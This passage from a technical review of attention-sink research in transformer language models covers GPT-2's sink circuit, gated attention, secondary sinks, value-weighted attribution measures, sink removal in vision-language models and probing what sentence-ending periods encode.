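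GPT-2 has another circuit. Each attention head adds a learned constant, the query bias $b$, to every query, so the score for token $j$ includes the term $b \cdot k_j$ whatever the query. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for the first position into massive activations in the three coordinates to which $b \cdot k_j$ is most sensitive. They then disabled the circuit's parts one at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens, taken from film reviews, math problems and code.

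| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding, but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Disable the three coordinates in the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Disable three random coordinates instead | 0.563 |

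The sink depended almost entirely on the first token's position vector, not on which word it was. But no part of this circuit is present in every model with sinks. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks or without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds sinks out of whatever components a model has.

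Models usually form sinks through massive activations, but these aren't necessary, and they aren't the reason training produces sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to massive activations and the collapse they cause in the first token's representation, rather than to the softmax. But although sinks and massive activations usually appear together, Sun and colleagues separated them in both directions by training models from scratch. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio of 46.0%. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the activation to 520 but left the ratio at 44.7%. Computing the training loss only at positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context raised the activation to 38,470 but lowered the ratio to 13.0%.

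### A bias, a switch or a brake on mixing

Ran-Milo and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues compared the sink to a bias term, a fixed extra score unrelated to the token's meaning. Sinks formed even on random text, and MIT HAN Lab reports that they did not form when Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with operations whose weights need not sum to 1. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 contributes to sinks.

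However, a sink seems to be more than a constant, because building a constant into the softmax doesn't always make the sink unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues added 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero, but the model still depended on its ordinary first tokens. Similarly, Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 can still direct substantial attention to the first token even though it has a learned sink parameter. One possible reason is that such a constant is the same for every query, while a real token has a key that some queries match better than others.

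This favors a second explanation, in which attending to the sink switches a head off. Guo and colleagues (2024) described "active-dormant" heads, which are active on some inputs and attend to a sink on others. The verb-object head in BERT fits that description. So does the finding in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that the sink's strength in the middle layers of Pythia 410M varied with the prompt. The two explanations are compatible if the sink's key and value are nearly constant, as a bias would be, while the attention it receives depends on the query.

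Barbero and colleagues (2025) suggested why switching heads off might help. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the representations can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this over-mixing by drawing attention away from the other tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab's summary of their results, a change to one token spread less through a model with a sink than through one without, and about 80% of the heads in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had sinks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found sinks in 52% to 81% of heads in three much smaller models, each with about 1 billion parameters.

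When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions with at least 2,048 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell to 1.2%. With a longer maximum length it was 5.8%, and perplexity did not get worse. These results are a problem for the over-mixing account, because over-mixing should be worst in long texts. They think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough, which a model trained only on long contexts seldom needs to do. The over-mixing account may still be right about what sinks do in ordinary models, but long contexts alone don't produce them.

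### What gated attention shows

Gated attention, which Qwen3-Next uses, offers a cleaner test, because it gives each head an explicit switch. The gate, which scales the head's output, depends on the representation at the current position:

$$o_i' = g(x_i)\, o_i.$$

If sinks exist to reduce a head's output, they should become unnecessary when a gate can do this instead. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in models trained with such a gate on 3.5 trillion tokens. Sun and colleagues also varied what the gate could depend on.

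| Gate | Sink ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| One per head, computed from the current representation | 6.4% |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current representation | 31.2% |
| One per head, learned but constant | 41.3% |
| Computed from the position only | 41.1% |
| Computed from the token's embedding only | 31.1% |

Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 in every case. Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could respond to the context. A constant gate barely reduced them. This is the best evidence that sinks work as switches, and it counts against a pure bias account. It doesn't distinguish the switch account from the over-mixing account, since a gate near zero also stops mixing.

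Whether gating removes sinks also depends on where the gate is placed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a test in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left attention to the first token at 0.297. A gate on the values treats every query alike, so it can't replace a switch that depends on the query. In the paper's own small models, gating also halved the largest activations but did not reduce sinks by a similar amount, so some gated models still have sinks.

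Peng and colleagues compared gated attention with a method that strengthens the first-token sink by reserving certain coordinates for it. At one learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model with gating had a sink rate of 0.5% and the one with reserved coordinates had a rate of 71%, but their average scores on six benchmarks were nearly the same, at 54.55 and 54.60. The ordinary model scored 52.26. A model apparently benefits from a good way to turn off an attention head's output, and a sink can provide this as well as a gate can.

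Li and colleagues, on the other hand, rescaled every head's output to a standard size, so a head could no longer produce a near-zero output by attending to a sink. Sinks became much weaker, as the switch account predicts, but validation loss also improved, from 2.78 to 2.74. Removing this way of turning heads off therefore did no overall harm, at least in these models, which had only 152 million parameters.

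### Sinks at later delimiters

Most of this evidence concerns the first token. A period in the middle of a text has no special position vector, can't be attended to by earlier tokens, and can attend to its whole sentence. The GPT-2 circuit and the argument from visibility therefore can't explain why it would become a sink. The switch and over-mixing accounts can explain why a model would use a later sink, since any token with a recognizable key and a short value vector would work, but they don't predict that the token will be a period rather than a noun.

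Sun and colleagues trace this to normalization in early layers, which makes the vectors of periods and newlines unusually large because their embeddings nearly line up with the scaling factors the model learned for that step. Many heads at these positions then attend mostly to the position itself. This puts a period in nearly the same situation as the first token, and the same feed-forward network can amplify it. Li and colleagues' experiment at position 10 gives this account causal support, although they isolated the position completely and a natural period is only nearly isolated.

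If a period becomes a sink in this way, it is a poor place to store a summary of its sentence, because it has gathered little from that sentence in the early layers, much as [SEP] did in BERT. After amplification, normalization also hides most of what distinguishes it from other sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarities between such tokens approach 1. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing sinks that were not at the start of the text improved performance, which would be surprising if the model needed summaries stored in those tokens.

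This argument applies only to periods with massive activations. Other periods may receive attention for their content. According to the "catch, tag, release" account, even a true sink can pass useful information to the tokens that attend to it.

### Secondary sinks

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* searched for secondary sinks, which form later in the network, by selecting tokens whose representation had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. Every model processed the same reasoning traces, which DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had generated for competition math problems.

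In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the secondary sinks looked like ordinary tokens until layer 22 of 48. The feed-forward network in that layer turned their vectors toward the first token's direction and made them far longer. These tokens remained sinks for 2 to 22 layers, and those with longer vectors lasted longer and drew more attention. They appeared where attention to the first token was weakest, which suggests that they compensate for that weakness.

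Unlike a period that attends mostly to itself from the start, a secondary sink has some twenty layers in which to gather information from earlier tokens before it converts. Those layers also help determine which tokens will convert. Replacing a future sink's vector with an average one in a layer before the conversion often prevented the sink from forming, and did so more reliably the later the layer.

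Secondary sinks can be digits as well as delimiters. In Qwen3-14B, 20% of them were newlines and 14% were the digit "1". The study describes these tokens as semantically uninformative, but a digit in a math problem is often informative. Secondary sinks appeared in several Qwen families but not in Llama 3.1, CodeLlama or Mathstral.

The study also concludes that extensive training on reasoning makes secondary sinks stronger. Its counts over 500 traces support this for training on math, but not for reasoning training in general.

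| General model | Secondary sinks | Related math or reasoning model | Secondary sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 20 | Qwen2-Math-7B | 114,579 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 149,922 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 258 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 497 | QwQ-32B | 116 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 684 | Qwen3-8B | 829 |

The large increases are all in the math models. These models also use a different position-encoding setting from the general models, so the training data may not be the only cause. The R1 distillation and QwQ, both made for long reasoning, have fewer secondary sinks than the general models of the same size.

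The counts also limit how much secondary sinks can explain. On a smaller set of 30 traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had 75 secondary sinks, an average of 2.5 per trace, even though a trace could run to thousands of tokens. Qwen3-32B had 33,727 on the same traces, an average of more than a thousand per trace. Secondary sinks could therefore account for much of the attention to punctuation in Qwen3-32B, but in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B nearly all periods must receive whatever attention they get for some other reason.

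## Does a heavily attended token add much to the layer's output?

A head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight before adding it to the output, so a large weight on a short vector can add less than a small weight on a long one. Suppose a head attends to a sink and to the words "key" and "drawer". The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have two dimensions instead of the usual 64 or 128:

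| | Sink | "key" | "drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Value vector | (−0.1, 0.05) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weight × value | (−0.08, 0.04) | (0.15, 0) | (0, 0.05) |

Summing the last row gives the output, (0.07, 0.09). The sink has more than five times the weight of "key", but its weighted vector is only 0.09 long, compared with 0.15 for "key". Researchers have proposed several ways to turn these weighted vectors into scores, and the scores disagree even in this small example.

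### The length of the weighted vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study and scored each token by the length of its weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has mapped it into the layer's common space. If all the vectors $f(x_j)$ were equally long, this score would rank tokens exactly as attention does. Their lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in one head of the second layer they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

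[SEP] tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The weighted vectors of [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation were generally short despite the heavy attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attending to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing, and unlike their own evidence, it doesn't depend on gradients. The evidence is weaker for periods, since many heavily attended periods could have vectors of ordinary length even with a correlation of −0.25.

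Word frequency may also explain part of the result for punctuation. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, but they did not receive systematically more or less attention. Periods and commas are the second and third most common items in BERT's vocabulary, so a period's vector may be short because periods are common, whether or not that period is a sink.

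Kobayashi and colleagues also tried their score on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths, while fast_align, a standard alignment program, had a rate of 28.4%. Attention weights did worse partly because they were often highest on the end-of-sentence token, whose vectors were short. The test measures whether the score matches what a translator would expect, not what changes the output, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

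### Value vectors in cache compression

Memory compression provides a more practical test. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in what is known as the KV cache, and some compression methods discard the tokens that seem least important. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied the attention $S_k$ that token $k$ had accumulated by the size of its value vector:

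$$I_k = S_k\, \|v_k\|_1,$$

where $\|v_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's coordinates. They tested two models with 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks with long texts, keeping half of the cache. The new score beat each of two attention-only methods on 12 to 14 of the tasks. Most gains were small, but on one set of trivia questions the F1 score rose from 79.1 to 86.6, which was as good as with the full cache.

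In Llama-2-7B-chat, the two main sinks were the start token and, in many texts, the first period or newline. The score ranked them near the bottom, even though the model depends on them, because their value vectors were close to zero in most heads from layer 3 to layer 31. Guo and colleagues therefore always kept the first 20 tokens, or the first 40 for the other model. The attention-only methods had no such rule, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the opening of the prompt rather than from using the value vectors.

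Later compression methods differ on whether to use value vectors. *SelKV* (2026) combines them with attention for the same reason as Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value vectors can differ in length by a factor of nearly 100, but found attention alone reliable enough for its method.

### Effective attention

A vector's length doesn't show whether other vectors duplicate or cancel it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by separating the part of the attention weights that affects a head's output from the part that doesn't.

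Write the weights from one position as a row vector $a$, and put the tokens' value vectors in the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the output is $aT$. If there are more tokens than dimensions in a value vector, the rows of $T$ can't all be independent, and there are nonzero vectors $n$ with $nT = 0$. Adding such an $n$ to $a$ changes the weights but not the output. These vectors form the null space of $T$, which has at least $d_s - d_v$ dimensions for $d_s$ tokens and $d_v$ value dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens has a null space of at least 64. Brunner and colleagues proved that, in general, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output even if the weights must stay positive and sum to 1. To remove the part that makes no difference, they subtract the projection of $a$ onto the null space. They call the remainder effective attention:

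$$a_{\text{eff}} = a - \text{proj}_{\text{null}}(a), \qquad a_{\text{eff}}\,T = aT.$$

The example above has three tokens and two dimensions, so its null space has a single direction, $n = (1,\ 0.1,\ -0.05)$. Subtracting the projection onto $n$ turns the weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) into about (−0.002, 0.070, 0.090). The sink's weight is now close to zero and slightly negative, which is possible because effective attention need not be positive or sum to 1.

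But "drawer" now has a larger coefficient than "key", although it had a third of the attention and an equally long value vector. The sink had moved the output away from "key" and toward "drawer", and effective attention includes this shift in the two words' coefficients. It gives the smallest coefficients that produce the output, which differ from the ones the model used.

In BERT, the large peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and the peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 both disappeared when Brunner and colleagues measured effective attention instead. Punctuation still received more effective attention than [SEP] or [CLS]. They also described one head in which attention to [CLS] vanished, but warned against drawing conclusions from a single case.

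*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) repeated the comparison of ordinary and effective attention with BERT models trained for five language tasks. A classifier sorted the attention maps by their visual pattern. A vertical stripe usually means that every position attends to the same special token. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, striped maps made up 28% of the ordinary attention maps and 11.5% of the effective ones. In the final layer, effective attention gave less weight to [SEP] and punctuation on most tasks and more to words such as nouns and verbs. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, whether it came from [CLS] itself or from other words.

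Kobayashi and colleagues had found that [CLS] contributed little. The results may disagree because Kobayashi's group used BERT as it was after pretraining, while Sun and Marasović trained it further on classification tasks, for which BERT bases its answer on the vector at [CLS]. The measures also differ in that a short vector can keep its effective attention if the other vectors can't easily reproduce it.

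Another drawback of effective attention is that it normally equals ordinary attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, because BERT's null space is then empty. This is true even if the vector at [SEP] is very short. Kobayashi and colleagues object to this dependence on text length. They also point out that the method accounts only for whether a weight cancels out, not for how long the vectors are.

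### Contribution weights

Contribution weights, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone introduced in 2026, take direction into account but keep the weights that the model used. Start from the output $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, with each value vector already mapped by the head's output matrix, and take the inner product of both sides with $o_i$:

$$\|o_i\|^2 = \sum_j \langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} v_j\rangle.$$

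Each term on the right belongs to one token. Dividing by $\|o_i\|^2$ gives the contribution weight,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, v_j),$$

and the contributions of all tokens sum to 1. A token has a positive contribution if its vector points partly in the direction of the output, and a negative one if it points partly the other way. For a whole layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the combined output of all heads as $o_i$, so the tokens in a head that barely affects the layer all get small contributions.

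In the example, $\|o\|^2 = 0.07^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.013$. The sink's contribution is

$$\frac{0.07 \times (-0.08) + 0.09 \times 0.04}{0.013} = \frac{-0.002}{0.013} \approx -0.15.$$

For "key" it is 0.0105/0.013, or about 0.81, and for "drawer" 0.0045/0.013, or about 0.35. All four measures can now be compared:

| Measure | Sink | "key" | "drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
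| Length of the weighted vector | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Effective attention | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Contribution weight | −0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A contribution weight counts only the part of a vector that lies along the output. The sink's weighted vector is nearly perpendicular to the output, so its contribution is only −0.15. Yet setting the sink's value to zero would change the output substantially, to (0.15, 0.05), which is 39% longer and points about 34 degrees away from the original.

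Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in contributions each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B on web text:

| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Cosine with the output | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Attention × relative length | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Attention × cosine | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length × cosine | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The amount of attention the first token gets barely predicts how much it adds to the layer's output. For later tokens, attention is the best single predictor but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The results on math problems were almost the same. The regression groups periods with words as later tokens, so it doesn't show whether a heavily attended period behaves more like a word or like the first token.

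On average, the first token received 71% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but supplied 14% of the layer's output. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it received 63% and supplied 24%. (The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model as for Llama-3.1-8B, so one of those rows may be a copying error.) The first token's share of the output was much smaller than its share of the attention, but still large for a single token.

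### The removal tests, with and without sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contributions are also more faithful, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they ranked the tokens by a score, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured the change in perplexity on math problems. The scores they compared were attention, attention times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight.

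In every model and at every removal rate, contributions were best at identifying which tokens would do the most damage if removed and which would do the least. Attention alone did worst, and including direction brought the largest improvement. When contributions determined which tokens to remove, Llama-3.1-8B could also lose more of them before its accuracy fell on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

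This is good evidence that attention weights leave out something important. But the experiment keeps the words and sets their value vectors to zero, which favors scores that include the value vectors. Deleting the words instead might produce smaller differences between the scores.

The main tests also exclude sinks, meaning tokens whose representations have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start token. In an appendix, Cunningham and Muça Cirone repeat the experiment with sinks included. Attention ranked the sinks highest, and the models collapsed as soon as the top-ranked tokens were removed. When tokens were ranked by contribution instead, the damage grew much more gradually. Attention would score better on the paper's own measure of comprehensiveness, which rewards greater damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead take the collapse as a sign that attention weights don't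 distinguish tokens the model needs structurally from tokens that matter for their meaning.

Their interpretation makes sense for someone looking for content, but it means contribution weights miss some positions the model needs. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scores ranked them among the least important tokens. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens therefore damaged this model early.

The collapse may be weak evidence of what sinks add in later layers. The first token's value vector helps turn it into a sink in the early layers, so setting that vector to zero from the first layer onward could prevent the sink from forming.

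### How a sink can matter without carrying content

Another of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's experiments avoids this problem. They multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 only in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the sink already exists. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell, though it should have changed little if the sink only absorbed attention.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information. The first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, which had a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. Small contributions from many unimportant tokens therefore add up along a shared direction, and the sink's value vector cancels part of the sum. When they set the sink's value vector to zero, the outputs of weakly active heads moved into the narrow range of directions that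 contains 90% of ordinary value vectors.

The cancellation also affects how a head becomes inactive. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's weight, $v_s$ its value vector, and $w$ the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their share of the remaining attention. Then

$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2\|v_s\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\langle v_s, w\rangle + (1-\alpha)^2\|w\|^2.$$

In the example, $w$ is (0.75, 0.25). Raising the sink's weight from 0.80 to 0.90 shortens the output from 0.114 to 0.072, but raising it further to 1 lengthens the output to 0.112, because the other tokens then have zero weight and can't cancel the sink's vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the output was shortest at sink weights well below 1.

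The rise in perplexity proves that the sink's value vector matters, but not that its direction is the reason. Testing that would require replacing the vector with one of the same length that points in a different direction.

The sink's influence here also can't come from the content of the text. When a text begins with the start token, that token can attend only to itself, so its value vectors are the same for every text. They act as constants that the rest of the network learned to rely on during training, so removing them can do damage, just as removing a bias term can. This argument doesn't apply to a sink on a period later in the text, because that token can attend to everything before it.

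A model trained without such a constant may not need one. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several steps, with attention in both directions, and their sinks move from one step to the next. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a half-billion-parameter model of this kind a special token as a stable sink. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 44.7% to 55.5%. When they fixed the token's value vector at zero in every layer, accuracy was 55.7%, and the two versions differed by less than one point on four other benchmarks. Llama's dependence on its sink's value is therefore probably learned in training and not required in every model, although this comparison covers only one small model of a different type.

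The same study shows that a sink's value vector can be short but not negligible. In LLaDA, a larger diffusion model, the value vectors of sinks had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. At these lengths, if a head gave 80% of its attention to a sink, the sink would add a vector of length 1.9 to the head's output, and all the other tokens together would add one of length 1.5 at most.

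### Removing sinks from images

In tests from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that removing sinks from vision-language models did almost no harm. An image token becomes a sink, they found, when its key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. To remove existing sinks, they reduced the component of each sink's key along that direction to the median for the image and left the sink's value unchanged.

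In the four models where this edit cleared the sinks from the attention map, the edited and unedited versions gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of the questions, and the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities was at most 0.004. Most of the attention that the image sinks lost went to the text sink, whose share rose by 0.10 to 0.21, and the object in question gained none.

This made so little difference because the image sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in a similar direction to the text sink's, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.8. Moving attention from an image sink to the text sink therefore replaced one small vector with a similar one. Removing the image sinks' contribution from a head's output barely changed the output's direction.

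This experiment doesn't show that the models can work without sinks, because most of the attention moved to another sink. In the same four models, the text sink's weighted vector was 38% to 66% as long as the full output. Redirecting attention from the image sinks to the rest of the image disturbed the output more than the first edit did. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised attention to the object by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed the same.

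In the limited-window layers of Gemma-4, where image sinks dominate the output, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. The weighted vectors of the image sinks there were 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the full output, which is possible because other vectors partly cancel them. Without them, the output's direction changed greatly, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.67 in the largest version and only 0.02 in the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images so that the whole prompt fit into the window, 37% to 49% of the question's attention went to the text before the image. The image sinks had apparently substituted for text outside the window. Their vectors clearly affect the output, but the length of these vectors doesn't show whether they hold information about the image, because a constant vector could be just as long.

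## Can a sentence's content be read from the delimiter that ends it?

To find out whether a period's representation depends on its sentence, researchers try to read the sentence back out of it. They run a language model on many texts, save the vector $h$ at one position in each, and train a separate program, called a probe, to predict something about the text from $h$ alone. The simplest probe is a linear classifier,

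$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. A decoder is a more ambitious probe. It is a language model that receives $h$ as its only input and writes out the text that produced it.

A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe has its own weights, and the model's later layers may not read the same direction. In vision transformers, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that a few background patches develop unusually long vectors, which contain more information about the whole image and less about their own patch than ordinary vectors do. When they gave the models spare tokens, called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. Yet at some of the vision sinks that Fesser and colleagues tested, inserting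 the value vector from a different image did comparatively little damage. The two groups may not have studied the same patches, but their results are compatible, because the rest of the network need not depend on all the information a vector contains.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) points out two more problems. A powerful probe can use correlations to infer something the vector doesn't contain. For example, a decoder trained on household stories might find only "key" in the vector and supply "drawer" itself. And when a probe fails, the information may still be in the vector in a form the probe can't read.

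### Truth at the closing punctuation

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple true and false statements and used probes to search for a direction that separates the two groups. One of their classifiers uses the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite this work as evidence that punctuation marks capture whether a statement is true. They also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found sentiment information at punctuation marks.

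Truth is a good test of pooling because it doesn't depend on any single word. "Paris is in Japan." is false only because of how its words combine, and a probe can read this from a vector only if the model has combined the words with facts it learned in training. However, truth is a yes-or-no property, so a period's vector could encode it and very little else about the sentence. False statements also tend to be less probable than true ones, so a probe might be detecting low probability instead of falsehood.

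Finding a statement's truth value at the period doesn't show that it can be found only there. In "Paris is in Japan.", the token "Japan" can already attend to every word of the statement, including itself. The period adds the information that the statement is over, since the sentence could have continued as "Paris is in Japan's top ten travel destinations".

### Rebuilding sentences word for word

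McCoy and colleagues tested how much of a sentence a decoder can recover from the vector of the period that ends it. They took this vector from seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, at five depths from the first layer to the last. For each model, depth and type of text, they trained a small transformer to write out the preceding words. They counted an output as correct only if every word was right and in the right order.

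| Text before the period | Example | Rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The spy helped the poet. | 100% in every model and layer |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber. | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | Typically above 50% |

These results leave little doubt that a period's vector can identify the sentence before it. But the simple sentences all followed one template, with 80 possible nouns and 16 possible verbs. That gives 102,400 possible sentences, so about 17 bits are enough to identify one. The vectors had between 1,600 and 5,376 coordinates and could hold far more than that. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B perfectly reconstructed every test text from a single embedding fitted to that text, although an ordinary period's vector may hold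 much less.

The perfect scores in the first layer are harder to interpret. At that depth, the model has moved information between positions only once, so the period's vector is roughly a mixture of its own embedding and the value vectors of the words. In thousands of dimensions, a decoder can usually separate such a mixture into its parts. The period's vector may therefore contain enough information to identify a short sentence even if the model never learned to summarize. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the accuracy arises this way.

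The decoder also had an advantage over the model's own heads. Before training it, McCoy and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same average and spread so that a few extreme ones wouldn't dominate. They point out that the decoder could have learned this rescaling itself. But the model's heads receive the vector only after normalization, so if the period has become a sink with massive activations, information that a decoder recovers from its other coordinates could have almost no effect on them.

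McCoy and colleagues then examined the form in which periods encode their sentences. They approximated each vector by

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ stands for a word and $r_i$ for its role in the sentence. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, so "spy" as the second word contributes something different from "spy" as the fifth. For complex sentences, the approximation worked well when a word's role was its position, counted from both ends of the sentence. It worked much less well when the role was grammatical, such as subject or object. The decoders were often more accurate with the approximations than with the real vectors, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that the real ones encode the same structure with added noise.

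A period in these models therefore seems to hold an imperfect record of the words in order, which is less like a summary than "pooling" might suggest. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show whether the models use the record, because a newly trained decoder extracted it.

### Comparing the delimiter with other tokens

McCoy and colleagues decoded only the periods, so their results don't show whether "poet" would have worked just as well. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared every kind of token. They combined a token's vectors from all layers into one embedding $e_i$ and trained a copy of the original model to reconstruct all the text before the token from it. The token's score is the reconstruction loss,

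$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

so a lower score means that the token holds more of its context. They trained the system on stories, textbooks and code, and applied it to fragments of Wikipedia articles.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average loss in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, while nouns were among the tokens with the highest. They suggest that models use minor tokens such as punctuation to collect memory or overall meaning. The ranking supports the idea that punctuation holds more context than the average word. Since many sentences end in a noun, it also suggests that the period often holds more context than the last word.

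But "the" ranks beside punctuation and doesn't end a sentence, so the explanation for the ranking can't be specific to boundaries. One possibility is that a noun's vector has to represent the noun itself, which the score ignores because it covers only the preceding text, while a period or "the" has little meaning of its own to represent. The word after either is also hard to guess without context, so keeping context at that position helps the model predict the next word, even if no later token attends to it.

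Combining all layers also hides differences between early and late ones. Some tokens become secondary sinks partway through the network, and they might hold their context before the change and lose most of it afterward. The decoder would still recover that context from the early layers, but an attention head in a late layer could get little of it from those tokens.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared a boundary with its neighbors more directly, using paragraph breaks. They saved a token's vectors from every layer, inserted them into a prompt containing only a start token and a paragraph break, and compared the model's continuation with the original paragraphs. They repeated this in Gemma-2-9B for the tokens within ten positions of the break, using texts with 20 pairs of topics. The continuation's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 for the break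 itself and 0.65 for tokens after it.

In one text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the similarity to the first topic fell from about 0.5 before the break to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the break. One would expect the opposite if the break mainly summarized the paragraph it closes. However, the method makes such a drop more likely because it has the model continue the text, and a model can have information about the previous paragraph without repeating it. Pochinkov and colleagues also found that the break causes information about the next paragraph to form in certain cases, but not generally.

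A second method roughly measured how much of the next paragraph could be read from the break. For Llama-3.2-3B, a trained linear map predicted an embedding of the next paragraph from the vectors at the break, and the embedding was then turned back into text. The similarity to the model's actual paragraph was 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text written from a blank prompt, 0.50 when the model was given the first five tokens of the paragraph, and 0.82 when it was given the whole context. So the break reveals about as much about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do. Later tokens may attend to a paragraph break for this reason, and it would then be a mistake to credit their attention to the sentence just before the break.

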